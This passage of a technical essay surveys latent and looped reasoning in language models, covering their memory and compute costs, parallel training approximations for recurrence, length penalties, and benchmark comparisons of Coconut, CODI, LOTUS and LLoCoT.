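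With eight loops run in parallel, decoding took only 23.3% longer than with no loops, despite about eight times as much arithmetic. Running the loops one after another took about 7.7 times as long as running them in parallel. Sun and colleagues estimate that their model performed about 27 operations per byte fetched, on a chip that can perform more than 300 in the time a byte takes to arrive. The slowdown grew with larger batches, and companies that keep their chips busy have less spare capacity for arithmetic. The parallel version was also somewhat less accurate than the sequential one, and the experiments used only models with about 0.6 billion parameters.

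### Repeating a layer or the whole stack

The order in which a model repeats its layers can also affect memory traffic. Ouro and Huginn run the whole looped block before repeating it, so three looped layers run in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Loopie, the model in *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), repeats each layer before moving to the next, in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Both orders need the same amount of arithmetic.

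Repeating each layer immediately could reduce fetching, because the chip may still have that layer's parameters in its fast on-chip memory. This works only if the whole layer fits, since the model has to finish the layer before repeating it. Large current chips have around 100 megabytes of on-chip memory. One layer of a 30-billion-parameter model with 37 layers takes up about 800 megabytes at one byte per parameter, so a single chip would still have to fetch most of it twice. If 16 chips split the layer between them, each share is 50 megabytes and might stay in memory for the second run. Using a small model or heavily compressed parameters could also make the layer fit.

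The order can't help when the whole looped block fits in fast memory, because the parameters are available either way. It also helps less in a mixture-of-experts model such as Loopie, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, if the second run selects different ones. Gao and colleagues argue for repeating each layer mainly because, during training, it keeps all the runs of a layer on the same group of chips. That doesn't show that it reduces traffic when the model generates text.

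### Writing less

Latent reasoning should also be compared with shorter written reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning often write far more than they need, and training can remove some of the excess without changing the architecture. Each token removed saves arithmetic, time and cache memory.

The simplest method subtracts a penalty for each token from the reward, but it can badly hurt performance. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested it on Llama-3.2-1B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The last column is the average reward these answers would earn, calculated from the other two columns.

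| Training steps | Accuracy | Average tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.21 |

The reward rose throughout training, so the training did optimize the formula it was given. At 0.005 per token, using 49 fewer tokens raised the reward by more than losing 18 points of accuracy lowered it. The model's reasoning was also short to begin with, so there was probably little to remove. *Selective Latent Thinking* presents this result as evidence that a length penalty isn't enough. The result does show that a crude penalty can fail, but it is weak evidence of what a better one could achieve on long chains of thought.

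Several newer methods try to remove only unhelpful text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes one from 2025, called L1, that puts a token budget in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it. Another method estimates how hard a problem is from the model's success rate and penalises long answers less on hard problems. According to the survey, standard length penalties reward redundant words in short answers and discourage words such as "wait" and "however" in long correct answers, even though these words often mark useful turns in the reasoning.

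*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much each reasoning step raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, then penalises the steps that contribute least. This cut the length of the reasoning by 64.3% on average, and accuracy rose by 5.7% over the original model.

If that reduction carried over to the 30-billion-parameter example, 1,000 tokens would become 357, and the cost would fall from 6 × 10¹³ FLOPs to 2.1 × 10¹³. The advantage of 100 continuous thoughts would shrink from a factor of 10 to 3.6. A model that loops its whole stack twice would have to finish in fewer than 179 tokens to save anything. The latent methods that ran 3.9 times as fast as written reasoning would also look less impressive, since 64.3% fewer tokens is already a 2.8-fold reduction. (These results come from different models and problems,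 so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

*Thinking Without Words* (2026) suggests that models could match the efficiency of latent reasoning by using short sequences of abstract tokens, which they sample from a fixed set like ordinary words. Each token carries only a few bits, far less than a hidden state can hold. If these tokens work as well as continuous thoughts, the savings must come mainly from leaving out unnecessary words rather than from the larger capacity of hidden states. People couldn't read the abstract tokens directly either, so this method would lose the main advantage of written reasoning for oversight.

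## Why is unwritten reasoning harder to train?

A transformer can learn from every position in a training text at once. A model that carries its top hidden state from one token to the next loses this advantage because it must process the text in order. Looped models keep it, but they do more arithmetic per token. In 2026, several groups found ways to approximate recurrence across tokens in parallel, mostly on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

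### Training in parallel and in order

When an ordinary 100-layer transformer trains on a text of 4,000 tokens, the hardware runs each layer at all 4,000 positions at once, so it finishes after 100 layer-steps.

If the bottom layer at each position also needs the top hidden state of the previous position, a 100-layer model has to run 399,900 layer-steps one after another before it can start on position 4,000.

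| Reading a 4,000-token text | Ordinary transformer | Looped 4 times | Recurrence across tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions processed at once | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1 |
| Layer-steps in sequence | 100 | 400 | 400,000 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 4 | About 1 |
| Fetches of the parameters | 1 | 4 | 4,000 |

With recurrence across tokens, the chips are idle most of the time. Processing many texts in parallel reduces the fetches per text, but each text still takes 400,000 layer-steps.

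*Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a small model that show how much slower sequential processing is than parallel training. A parallel training step on 256 texts of 2,048 tokens each took 0.44 seconds on eight chips. An ordinary transformer took 10.7 milliseconds per token to generate text. At that speed, reading a 4,000-token text one token at a time would take 43 seconds, not counting parameter updates. Software designed for sequential training could be faster, but it would need to be much faster to match parallel training.

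Loops avoid the wait because each loop needs only the previous loop's results, which the hardware has already computed at every position. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that this limits what loops can do. If a model has to keep updating its picture of a situation as the text goes on, each update moves the result to a higher layer, and extra loops only postpone the point where the layers run out. On this argument, a model that can track any kind of change indefinitely has to be trained in sequence.

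Some simpler recurrences can run in parallel. If each new state is a linear function of the old one, hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ, two updates in a row reduce to one update of the same form:

h₂ = (a₂a₁)h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

The hardware can then combine 4,000 updates in pairs, as with the cup shuffles, and finish in 12 rounds. Mamba, a well-known alternative to the transformer, uses this kind of update. But a pass through 100 transformer layers isn't linear, and two passes don't reduce to one. Wang and colleagues point out that designers usually combine linear recurrence with ordinary transformer layers, which represent what the linear part can't.

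### Backpropagation through time

To train a model, software calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the prediction error. This procedure, called backpropagation, starts at the output and works back through the layers. In a recurrent model, an error at position 4,000 may come from what the model stored in its hidden state at position 3,000. The software must then work back through every position in between, which researchers call backpropagation through time.

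The effect of the state at position s on the state at a later position t is a product:

∂hₜ/∂hₛ = Jₜ × Jₜ₋₁ × … × Jₛ₊₁

Each J is a matrix that describes how a small change in one state alters the next. If every matrix enlarged a change by 1%, the change would grow about 21,000-fold over 1,000 positions, and one update could badly damage the model. If every matrix shrank it by 1%, only about 0.004% would remain, too little to learn from. *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026) lists unstable optimisation as a drawback of recurrent models, along with their historically poor use of AI chips. Attention should reduce the problem, because it also connects distant positions directly. Similar matrix products arise across loops, which is one reason models can't loop indefinitely.

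Backpropagation also takes a lot of memory, because it reuses intermediate results from the forward pass. With 100 layers, 4,000 positions and hidden states of 8,192 two-byte numbers, storing one state per layer and position takes about 6.6 gigabytes per text. An ordinary transformer stores as much per text, but it needs only a few texts at once to use its chips fully. A recurrent model might need 1,000, which would take 6.6 terabytes. Software can save memory by storing only some of the results and recomputing the others, but this adds arithmetic.

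Truncation limits both problems by stopping the backward calculation after a fixed number of steps, but the model then can't learn from consequences that appear later. Huginn's developers truncated the calculation through its loops. When Wang and colleagues cut the calculation at every handover of the hidden state, their model gained much less from the recurrence. *Attention Latent Feedback* cites a 2026 result by Xiong and colleagues that, with the same training compute, running fewer loops and backpropagating through all of them can work better than truncating a longer series.

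### Approximating the recurrence in parallel

Most of the 2026 designs avoid sequential training by running the whole text through the model several times:

1. The model processes all positions in parallel as an ordinary transformer, which gives a first estimate of each top hidden state.
2. The software moves each state one position to the right and adds it to the input there. The model then processes all positions again.
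3. The software repeats this with the new states.

Each extra pass carries the feedback one position further. Guaranteeing the exact result for a 4,000-token text would take 4,000 passes, but developers usually stop after two to four. Three passes take 300 layer-steps in sequence and three times the arithmetic of an ordinary pass.

Huang and colleagues compared this shortcut with exact training on texts of 256 tokens, which are short enough to process in order. They also tested an interleaved version, which updates half the positions and then uses the results to update the other half. The scores are in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

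| Training method | Passes in sequence | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1 | 1.082 | 1.040 |
| Recurrent, interleaved | 3 | 1.070 | 1.027 |
| Recurrent, repeated full passes | 4 | 1.068 | 1.025 |
| Recurrent, exact | 256 | 1.066 | 1.023 |

The interleaved method achieved about three-quarters of the improvement from exact training, and repeated full passes about 88%. A method that uses less compute splits the text into blocks and passes a state only from one block to the next. With blocks of 256 tokens, it did no better than an ordinary transformer.

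Interleaved training should cost about twice as much as ordinary training, but in Huang and colleagues' measurements each step took 2.96 times as long. Their 24-layer recurrent model scored 0.695, against 0.699 for an ordinary transformer with the same estimated compute. An ordinary transformer trained on three times as many tokens as the recurrent model scored 0.694. If the measured slowdown applies at this size, both would have taken about the same time to train, so the advantage disappears. (The recurrent model would still have needed only a third of the text.)

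Developers can also save compute by adding recurrence late. Wang and colleagues trained their model as an ordinary transformer on the first 75% of the data. They then used two passes for 22% and three for the last 3%, so training took

0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28

times the usual compute. *Attention Latent Feedback* uses two passes for the final quarter, which comes to 1.25 times. However, small tests by Wang and colleagues found that models improved more when the recurrent stage was longer.

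It is unclear why so few passes work, but it may be because these models hardly use long unwritten chains. Wang and colleagues took four answers from a 24-layer model, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the model's KV cache from the text. Three parallel passes reproduced the keys and values to within about 1.2%, and the most likely next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. The recurrence could have chained about 10,000 layer-steps over such an answer, but the 72 layer-steps in three passes gave almost the same result. These are only four answers from one small model, and other tests show some use of longer chains. When a text kept overwriting the values of several variables, the model's hidden states represented the latest values best if feedback had run through the whole text.

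### What written tokens add to training

Even if parallel approximations solve the speed problem, there are other reasons to expect models to learn more easily from written steps.

Pretraining data contains plenty of written reasoning but no hidden thoughts for a model to imitate. As STaR showed, a model also can't learn from its own attempts until some of them succeed. It is still unknown whether a model could learn to reason in continuous thoughts from scratch. Coconut avoided the question by starting with written steps and replacing them with continuous thoughts in stages.

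Recurrence across tokens reduces the problem because the model still predicts ordinary text at every position. But predicting ordinary text does little to train it to leave steps out. In Wang and colleagues' base model, feedback reduced the median length of MATH-500 answers only from 486 tokens to 467, and answers on a programming test grew from 96 to 108. Answers often became shorter when the prompt contained no worked examples, but this effect weakened after the model was trained on written solutions. Wang and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that these solutions, which came from ordinary written reasoning, taught the model to write everything out again.

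Sampling also helps reinforcement learning, which needs different attempts to compare. If a model reasons in continuous thoughts without any random choice, it produces the same thoughts on every attempt at a problem. If the answers are also the same, GRPO's formula gives no training signal. Adding random noise to the hidden states would make the attempts differ, but it is conjecture that they would differ as usefully as attempts made by sampling words. Recurrence across tokens keeps the sampling. Wang and colleagues' model did better on coding problems when it had three attempts, which suggests that feedback hadn't made its answers too similar.

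Tokens may also stop small errors from growing. A slight error in the top hidden state usually leaves the most likely token unchanged, so the next position receives that token's exact embedding. When the hidden state is fed back instead, the error goes back into the model with it. Wang and colleagues saw this kind of instability in a model trained with at most two passes, whose predictions got worse when they ran it for more. Including three passes in just 3% of the training kept a similar model stable for 1,000 passes. The same schedule failed when they doubled the training data, and they had to use more passes near the end. Training can therefore at least partly fix the problem of accumulating errors. No one has shown that rounding to tokens makes models reason better overall, and it can hurt when the chosen token is wrong.

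### Does reinforcement learning remove the disadvantage?

The speed argument is weaker if companies use more of their compute after pretraining. They used to put about 100 times as much compute into pretraining as into later training, but xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that the two were about equal. In reinforcement learning, a model already has to write its attempts one token at a time, so recurrence adds little delay, about 2% in Wang and colleagues' test and 9% in Huang and colleagues'.

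But writing the attempts is only part of the work. To update the parameters, the software often has to calculate how likely the current model is to write each token of an attempt that a slightly older version wrote. An ordinary transformer can do this in one parallel pass, because the whole attempt is available. For a recurrent model, the probability of an attempt y on problem x also depends on the hidden states:

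log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁)

These states change whenever the parameters change, so an exact calculation has to go through the attempt in order again.

The software could reuse the states it stored when the model wrote the attempt, or estimate new ones with a few parallel passes. Wang and colleagues found that the error in the estimated probabilities stopped falling after about three passes, but they didn't try either method in reinforcement learning. If the software reuses stored states, it also treats them as fixed, so the model gets no direct signal about what it should have put in them. The model would need that signal to learn to reason well without writing.

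Huang and colleagues ran a small test with GRPO on GSM8K, using stored states as the starting point for parallel passes. Their recurrent model solved 14% of the problems in one attempt and 50% within 16 attempts. Without the stored states, it solved 12% and 41%, and an ordinary transformer solved 7% and 38%. The result is encouraging, but these models are far too weak to show whether the method would work for long chains of reasoning.

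### What the 2026 designs have shown

Wang and colleagues did the largest of these training runs, using up to 400 billion tokens to train a model with 1 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after instruction tuning, with one attempt per mathematics problem and three per programming problem.

| | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | With feedback, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
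|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | 1 | 1.28 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 68.4 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 46.4 | 45.4 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3 | 40.6 | 41.9 |

Feedback helped on three of the four tests, although only slightly on MBPP. A second pass over the prompt raised all four scores above those of the ordinary model trained on the same data. The recurrent model used 28% more pretraining compute, so the comparison isn't compute-matched. Its clearest benefit is that it learns more from the same text and takes hardly any more compute to run.

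*Attention Latent Feedback* improves on this design by letting each part of the model select from several of the previous token's deeper results. In a separate test, a state from slightly below the top layer worked better than the top layer's state, perhaps because the top layer specialises in predicting the next token. With 1.6 billion parameters, the full design matched an ordinary model trained on 1.38 times as many tokens. Two passes in the last quarter use 1.25 times the compute, so the net saving in training compute is about 10%. A 4-billion-parameter version raised average accuracy on 17 tests from 45.1% to 47.0%.

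*T^2MLR* (2026) passes a hidden state from a middle layer to an earlier middle layer at the next token, so the state doesn't have to resemble a token embedding. It also limits how far backpropagation goes back. Wang and colleagues describe tests on artificial tracking tasks and, after further training on mathematics, on GSM8K.

Huang, He and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied whether a recurrent model should use extra compute for more layers or more steps (*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, 2026). They inserted one continuous thought after every written token and passed the resulting state to the next token. This doubles the number of layers the model runs per written token, so they compared the model with an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers.

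With the smallest training budget, the ordinary transformer beat the recurrent model by 0.014 bits per byte. With the largest, it led by only 0.001 (0.717 against 0.718), although the recurrent model had 46% fewer parameters and was trained on about half as much text. The recurrent model also overtook a transformer that ran its layers twice, which scored 0.729. In a smaller test, the score worsened from 0.783 to 0.792 when the researchers stopped passing the thought's state to the next token, so the recurrence itself was helping.

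The comparison is somewhat biased towards the recurrent model because its estimated training compute leaves out the first pass over the written tokens, which would add roughly a quarter. The experiment therefore shows a saving in parameters and training text but not in compute. It measured only text prediction, so the extra thoughts may not help as much with reasoning. Using more thoughts than in training also didn't help. When a model was trained with at most one thought per token, its score worsened from 0.783 with one thought to 0.792 with two and 0.835 with four.

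*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes keeping the recurrence exact and accepting sequential training for half of the model. A 48-layer encoder processes the known text in parallel, then a 48-layer decoder processes it one token at a time, carrying its final state from each token to the next. For a 4,000-token text, the decoder alone takes 192,000 layer-steps in sequence. Zhang wants to backpropagate through the whole text and recompute every state during reinforcement learning, which would avoid the errors of parallel approximations but give up much of their speed. It is not yet known whether the design reasons better or runs efficiently on real hardware, and Zhang writes that such gains "remain to be established".

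## What happened when written steps were replaced by vectors?

Small models that reason in vectors need far fewer steps than models that write out their reasoning, and on one set of logic puzzles they also got more answers right. But they did almost as well on those puzzles with the vectors removed. The vectors did help on school mathematics, but the early methods either lost accuracy or fell further behind written reasoning as the models got larger. Two methods from 2026 roughly match written reasoning in models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, but both require extra arithmetic operations.

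### Removing the steps altogether

The training recipe behind Coconut comes from an experiment that used no vectors. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, took a model that had learned to write out its steps and deleted the steps a few tokens at a time while training continued. To multiply 12 by 34, the model first learned to write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. It then had to reach 408 without the first digit of that working, then without the first two, until only the question was left. At each point the training minimises

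−log P(y, zₛ₊₁ … zₘ | x)

where x is the question, z₁ to zₘ are the tokens of the written steps, y is the answer and s is the number of tokens removed so far. The method is called stepwise internalization.

With this training, GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, multiplied two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing any steps. The same model trained only on answers scored 29% on four-digit numbers and 0% on nine-digit ones. The written steps for nine digits take 246 tokens, and leaving them out made the model 11 times as fast. It also reduced the total computation, since the question, steps and answer together shrink from 284 tokens to 38. The result fits the theory, because fixed-depth circuits can multiply long numbers. GPT-2 already had enough layers, but ordinary training had not taught it to use them. At eleven digits the model could no longer internalize all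 the steps, but a version that still wrote some of them was over 70% accurate and four times as fast as writing them all.

School mathematics was harder to internalize. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 38% when trained only on answers, 51% after internalizing the steps, and 68% when it wrote them out. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, gained almost nothing from internalizing them, scoring 31% compared with 28% from training only on answers and 74% with written steps. The method was also fragile. When Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested it on GPT-2 in *CODI*, accuracy fell from 30.1% with bare equations, the format Deng and colleagues had used, to 3.2% with solutions in full sentences. Llama 3.2 1B reached 19.0% with bare equations, well below the 30.9% it scored when trained only on answers.

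### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, kept the gradual removal but put continuous thoughts where the written steps had been. For a problem with three steps, the stages look like this:

```
Stage 0: question → step 1 → step 2 → step 3 → answer
Stage 1: question → [thought] → step 2 → step 3 → answer
Stage 2: question → [thought] [thought] → step 3 → answer
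Stage 3: question → [thought] [thought] [thought] → answer
```

On logic puzzles, one vector, or "thought", replaced each written step. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) follows the original schedule, removing one more written step every five epochs (passes through the training data), so none remain after 30 epochs. On GSM8K, Hao and colleagues used two thoughts per step for three stages and then removed any remaining written steps, which gave six thoughts per problem.

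Training measures error only on the text after the thoughts, so a thought doesn't have to encode the sentence it replaced. It can be any vector that helps predict that text. Each thought depends on the one before it, so training on a problem with six thoughts takes seven forward passes in sequence.

The two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA, use statements about invented categories, such as "every yumpus is a rempus". The model has to find a chain of these statements that links one category to another. Hao and colleagues designed ProsQA to contain more dead ends than ProntoQA. Their results for GPT-2 are below, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Coconut's counts include its six thoughts.

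| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Same stages, pause tokens in place of thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, nothing in place of thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Answers only | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |

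Coconut replaced written steps with vectors. This raised accuracy on ProsQA by 19.5 points and used less than a third of the tokens. On ProntoQA, accuracy was about the same with a tenth of the tokens, and on GSM8K it fell by 8.8 points.

A pause token is a learned input that is the same for every problem, so it gives the model another position to compute at but returns no results to the first layer. In the middle rows, models with pause tokens, or with nothing in place of the vectors, came within 1.5 points of Coconut on ProsQA. Nearly all of the improvement there therefore came from removing the written steps in stages. Hao and colleagues remark that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the logic tasks. The vectors helped most clearly on GSM8K, the one task where Coconut scored lower than written steps. Models with vectors scored 10 points higher there than models with pause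 tokens, and accuracy rose as the number of vectors per step went from zero to one to two.

Coconut reduces computation on GSM8K, but only modestly. Deng and colleagues put a typical question at 53 tokens, so the total number of positions, including the question, falls by roughly a fifth, from about 78 to 61.

Hao and colleagues also interrupted the model after one or two thoughts and had it continue in words. In one puzzle, the most likely next category was "lempus" (probability 0.33) after the first thought and "rorpus" (0.87), on a different branch, after the second. They took this as a sign of breadth-first search, in which the model keeps several routes open and drops the bad ones later, as in the superposition proofs.

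### CODI

Shen and colleagues blamed Coconut's weakness on GSM8K on its stages, since a model that learns one stage badly carries the damage into the next. CODI trains in a single stage. The same model solves each problem twice, once with written steps and once with six continuous thoughts, and learns to give the right answer both times. A third training signal pulls the hidden states of the two runs together at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". It minimises

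(1/M) × Σₗ |h_written(l) − h_latent(l)|

over the model's M layers, and adjusts only the latent run. By the time the model reaches the colon, attention has gathered information from all the written steps, so the hidden state there gives the thoughts something to aim for beyond the answer itself. (Shen and colleagues left the last step out of the written run, because it contains the answer and the model could simply copy it.)

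In tests by Shen and colleagues, GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8K with vectors and 44.1% with written steps. It answered 2.7 times as fast with vectors, or 5.9 times as fast when the written solutions used full sentences. The accuracy gap was wider for Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 55.6% with vectors and 61.6% with written steps.

### Do the answers depend on the vectors?

Other groups have reproduced Coconut's scores. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025), Zhang, Tang and colleagues retrained GPT-2 and got 34.2% on GSM8K, 99.9% on ProntoQA and 96.3% on ProsQA. Researchers still disagree about whether the vectors are responsible for these scores.

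The simplest test of the vectors is to remove them. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of GPT-2, then had them answer with neither written steps nor vectors.

| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts → without | GSM8K, with thoughts → without |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
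| Pause tokens, same stages as Coconut | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
| Coconut with the stages mixed | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |

Coconut's answers on ProsQA do not change after the deletion. CODI, which feeds vectors back but has no stages, scores 80.0% on ProsQA, about the same as the 79.0% that GPT-2 got with written steps. The pause-token model, which has the stages but feeds nothing back, scores 95.4%. Both comparisons again suggest that the improvement over written steps comes from the stages.

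Coconut loses 28 points on GSM8K when its thoughts are deleted, but this overstates what they contribute. By the end of its training, Coconut is no longer trained to answer without them, so the deletion tests it under conditions it wasn't trained for. Hao and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 through the same stages with no thoughts, and it scored 21.6%. Compared with that model, the thoughts add about 14 points.

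The last row is odd because this model does better on GSM8K without the vectors. Part of its training used examples from other stages, including those with written steps, so it may go back to writing steps when the vectors are removed. Its score without them, 39.1%, is close to the 41.9% that GPT-2 reached with written steps.

A model might also use its thoughts when it has them and fall back on another method when it doesn't, in which case deletion would miss their influence. To check this, Aswal and colleagues ran the model on one problem, ran it again on a second problem with a different answer, and copied selected hidden states from the first run into the second. They scored how far this restored the first run's output:

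recovery = 1 − D(patched) / D(unpatched)

D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities are from those of the first run. A score of 1 means the copied states restored the first output completely. On ProsQA, copying the thoughts restored nothing, while copying the hidden states of the question restored a great deal. On GSM8K, copying all the thoughts together had the strongest effect of any set of positions in both Coconut and CODI.

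Aswal and colleagues also looked for signs of breadth-first search. The pause-token model showed the same pattern as Coconut, with probability concentrating on the categories that lead to the target, although it can't pass one thought's result to the next. The mixed-stage Coconut, which does pass results on, showed the reverse. *Reasoning by Superposition* found that Coconut's thoughts lined up with reachable categories in all three of its training runs, so the pattern is stable, but it isn't evidence that passing results between thoughts produces the pattern or that the answer depends on it.

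In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) made smaller deletions. They set one of six thoughts to zero in Coconut and CODI models of up to 4 billion parameters and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, 10 to 20% or more of the answers changed in several models. On CommonsenseQA, the figure was mostly below 10%, and stronger models changed their answers less on both benchmarks. Deleting a thought often directly affected a much later one, whereas in written reasoning the effect mostly passed from each step to the next. This makes it doubtful that the six thoughts are six sequential steps of a calculation.

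Zhang and colleagues gave the harshest assessment, calling Coconut's continuous thoughts placeholders. In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they replaced the reasoning for each question with reasoning the same model had produced for a different question. When the reasoning was text, Llama 3 8B changed 52.8% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. With continuous thoughts, it changed 17.9% of its answers and its accuracy stayed at 61%.

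The researchers also trained Coconut on multiple-choice questions where option C was correct about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, it then chose C in about 70% of its mistakes, up from roughly 30%. In another experiment, they gave every training question a passage that hinted at the right answer. The model then scored close to 100% when the hint was right, 13% without a hint and almost zero when the hint was wrong.

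Hao and colleagues could reasonably object to the swapping test. The models had learned to use thoughts on ProntoQA, with one epoch of training per stage instead of the original five, and Coconut's own results show that models can solve ProntoQA without them. MMLU mostly tests recall. A written chain on a multiple-choice question also tends to name an option, so a chain from another question will change the answer however the model reasons. The shortcut tests are also hard to interpret. The share of errors that followed the planted hint rose from 20% after the first epoch to nearly 100% from the second onward, but the second epoch both introduced the thoughts and repeated the misleading data. A model with written steps might have learned the same shortcut.

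"Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" could cite GSM8K as support, since deleting, zeroing or copying the latent thoughts changes the answers. The ProsQA results are harder to reconcile with its argument. The paper introduced ProsQA to show the advantage of searching in latent space, but the search seems to need neither the latent thoughts nor the feeding of hidden states back into the model.

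### Refining many vectors in parallel

In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) criticize Coconut and CODI for generating thoughts one after another and for not specifying what each thought should contain. Their method, LOTUS, puts 150 blank positions after the question, in six blocks of 25. The whole model then runs over all of them six times, and each run adds the previous result to the input. During training, after the last run, each position must predict one particular token of the written solution, with blocks and solution steps matched in order. LOTUS is a looped transformer built from an ordinary pretrained model rather than one pretrained with loops.

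The table shows the GSM8K accuracy that Fan and colleagues report for each method. *SIM-CoT* (2025) extends CODI by using a separate decoder to supervise each thought with its corresponding written step.

| Model | Written steps | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.4% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.5% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

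CODI's deficit grows from less than a point to almost 11 as the model gets larger, while LOTUS stays within 1.5 points at every size. At 3 billion parameters, LOTUS's reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds instead of 339, and 141 instead of 964 when solutions were in full sentences, at about the same accuracy. LOTUS needs both its token targets and its repeated runs. It scored 63.3% without the targets and 14.6% with two runs instead of six. Adding a seventh run, which it had not been trained with, did not improve the score.

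LOTUS is faster than written reasoning despite doing more arithmetic. Its six runs over 150 positions make 900 position-passes, while the written solutions on GSM8K are only about 24 tokens long. At 2N FLOPs per position-pass or token, LOTUS does nearly 40 times as much arithmetic in its reasoning phase, or about 12 times as much once the question is included. As with InfuseLoop, the speed comes from using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle when a chip serves one user. Widening the blank space from 6 positions to 300 added only 30 milliseconds.

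LOTUS's vectors are unusually easy to read. When Fan and colleagues passed them through the model's output layer, the correct token of the written solution ranked first at 70.9% of positions. But readable vectors may not contribute to the answer. In their control experiments, Aswal and colleagues could decode intermediate results even from pause tokens, which had little effect on the answer.

GSM8K is also an easy test for a method with a fixed amount of space, because 99% of its problems have at most six steps and six blocks are therefore enough. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated tens of thousands of tokens on harder mathematics, and nobody has shown that a few hundred vectors can replace that many tokens. Every method here also relied on written solutions for training.

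*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method, called LLoCoT, to programming. A separate network compresses each written chain of thought into 64 vectors, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters learns to produce all 64 in two runs. The model predicts a probability distribution for each vector and samples from it. Repeated attempts can therefore differ, as reinforcement learning requires, but so far the model has been trained only on worked examples.

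LLoCoT scored an average of 63.6% across four versions of two programming tests, against 63.2% for the same model with written reasoning. The first token of the answer appeared after 0.09 seconds instead of 3.17, but the total time fell only from 15.2 seconds to 11.5 because most of it goes into writing the program. Grau García and colleagues report that LLoCoT used nearly twice the memory of written reasoning and 1.6 times as many FLOPs, at 2.8 × 10¹² per problem. It also used more FLOPs than the other latent method they tested.

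We can learn little about reasoning from these accuracy figures. Training on answers alone gave 62.7%, and written reasoning added only half a percentage point. In a simpler version of LLoCoT, accuracy peaked at three loops and was lower at eight, which is not what one would expect if the loops were performing a long calculation.

*Thinking Without Words*, by Keshav Ramji and colleagues, uses a method called abstract chain of thought, in which each abstract token takes as much compute as a written one. A shorter chain therefore reduces both arithmetic and delay, whereas LOTUS and LLoCoT don't reduce both.

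The last table compares each method with the same model writing out its steps. Most of the FLOPs entries follow from the number of positions each method processes, but LLoCoT's is its developers' own count.

| Method and model size | Task | Sequential steps, written → latent | Change in accuracy (points) | What fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise internalization, 117 million | Nine-digit multiplication | 246 → 0 | −1 | FLOPs and delay |
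| Stepwise internalization, 7 billion | GSM8K | About 24 → 0 | −17 | FLOPs and delay |
| Coconut, 124 million | GSM8K | About 23 → 6 | −8.8 | FLOPs and delay |
| Coconut, 124 million | ProsQA | About 41 → 6 | +19.5, nearly all without the thoughts too | FLOPs and delay |
| CODI, 124 million | GSM8K | About 23 → 6 | −0.4 | FLOPs and delay |
| CODI, 1 billion | GSM8K | About 23 → 6 | −6.0 | FLOPs and delay |
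| LOTUS, 3 billion | GSM8K | About 24 → 6 | −1.5 | Delay only; FLOPs rose about 12-fold |
| LLoCoT, 1.7 billion | Programming | About 82 → 2 | +0.4 | Delay only; FLOPs rose 1.6-fold |

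## Do looped models beat ordinary models at equal compute?

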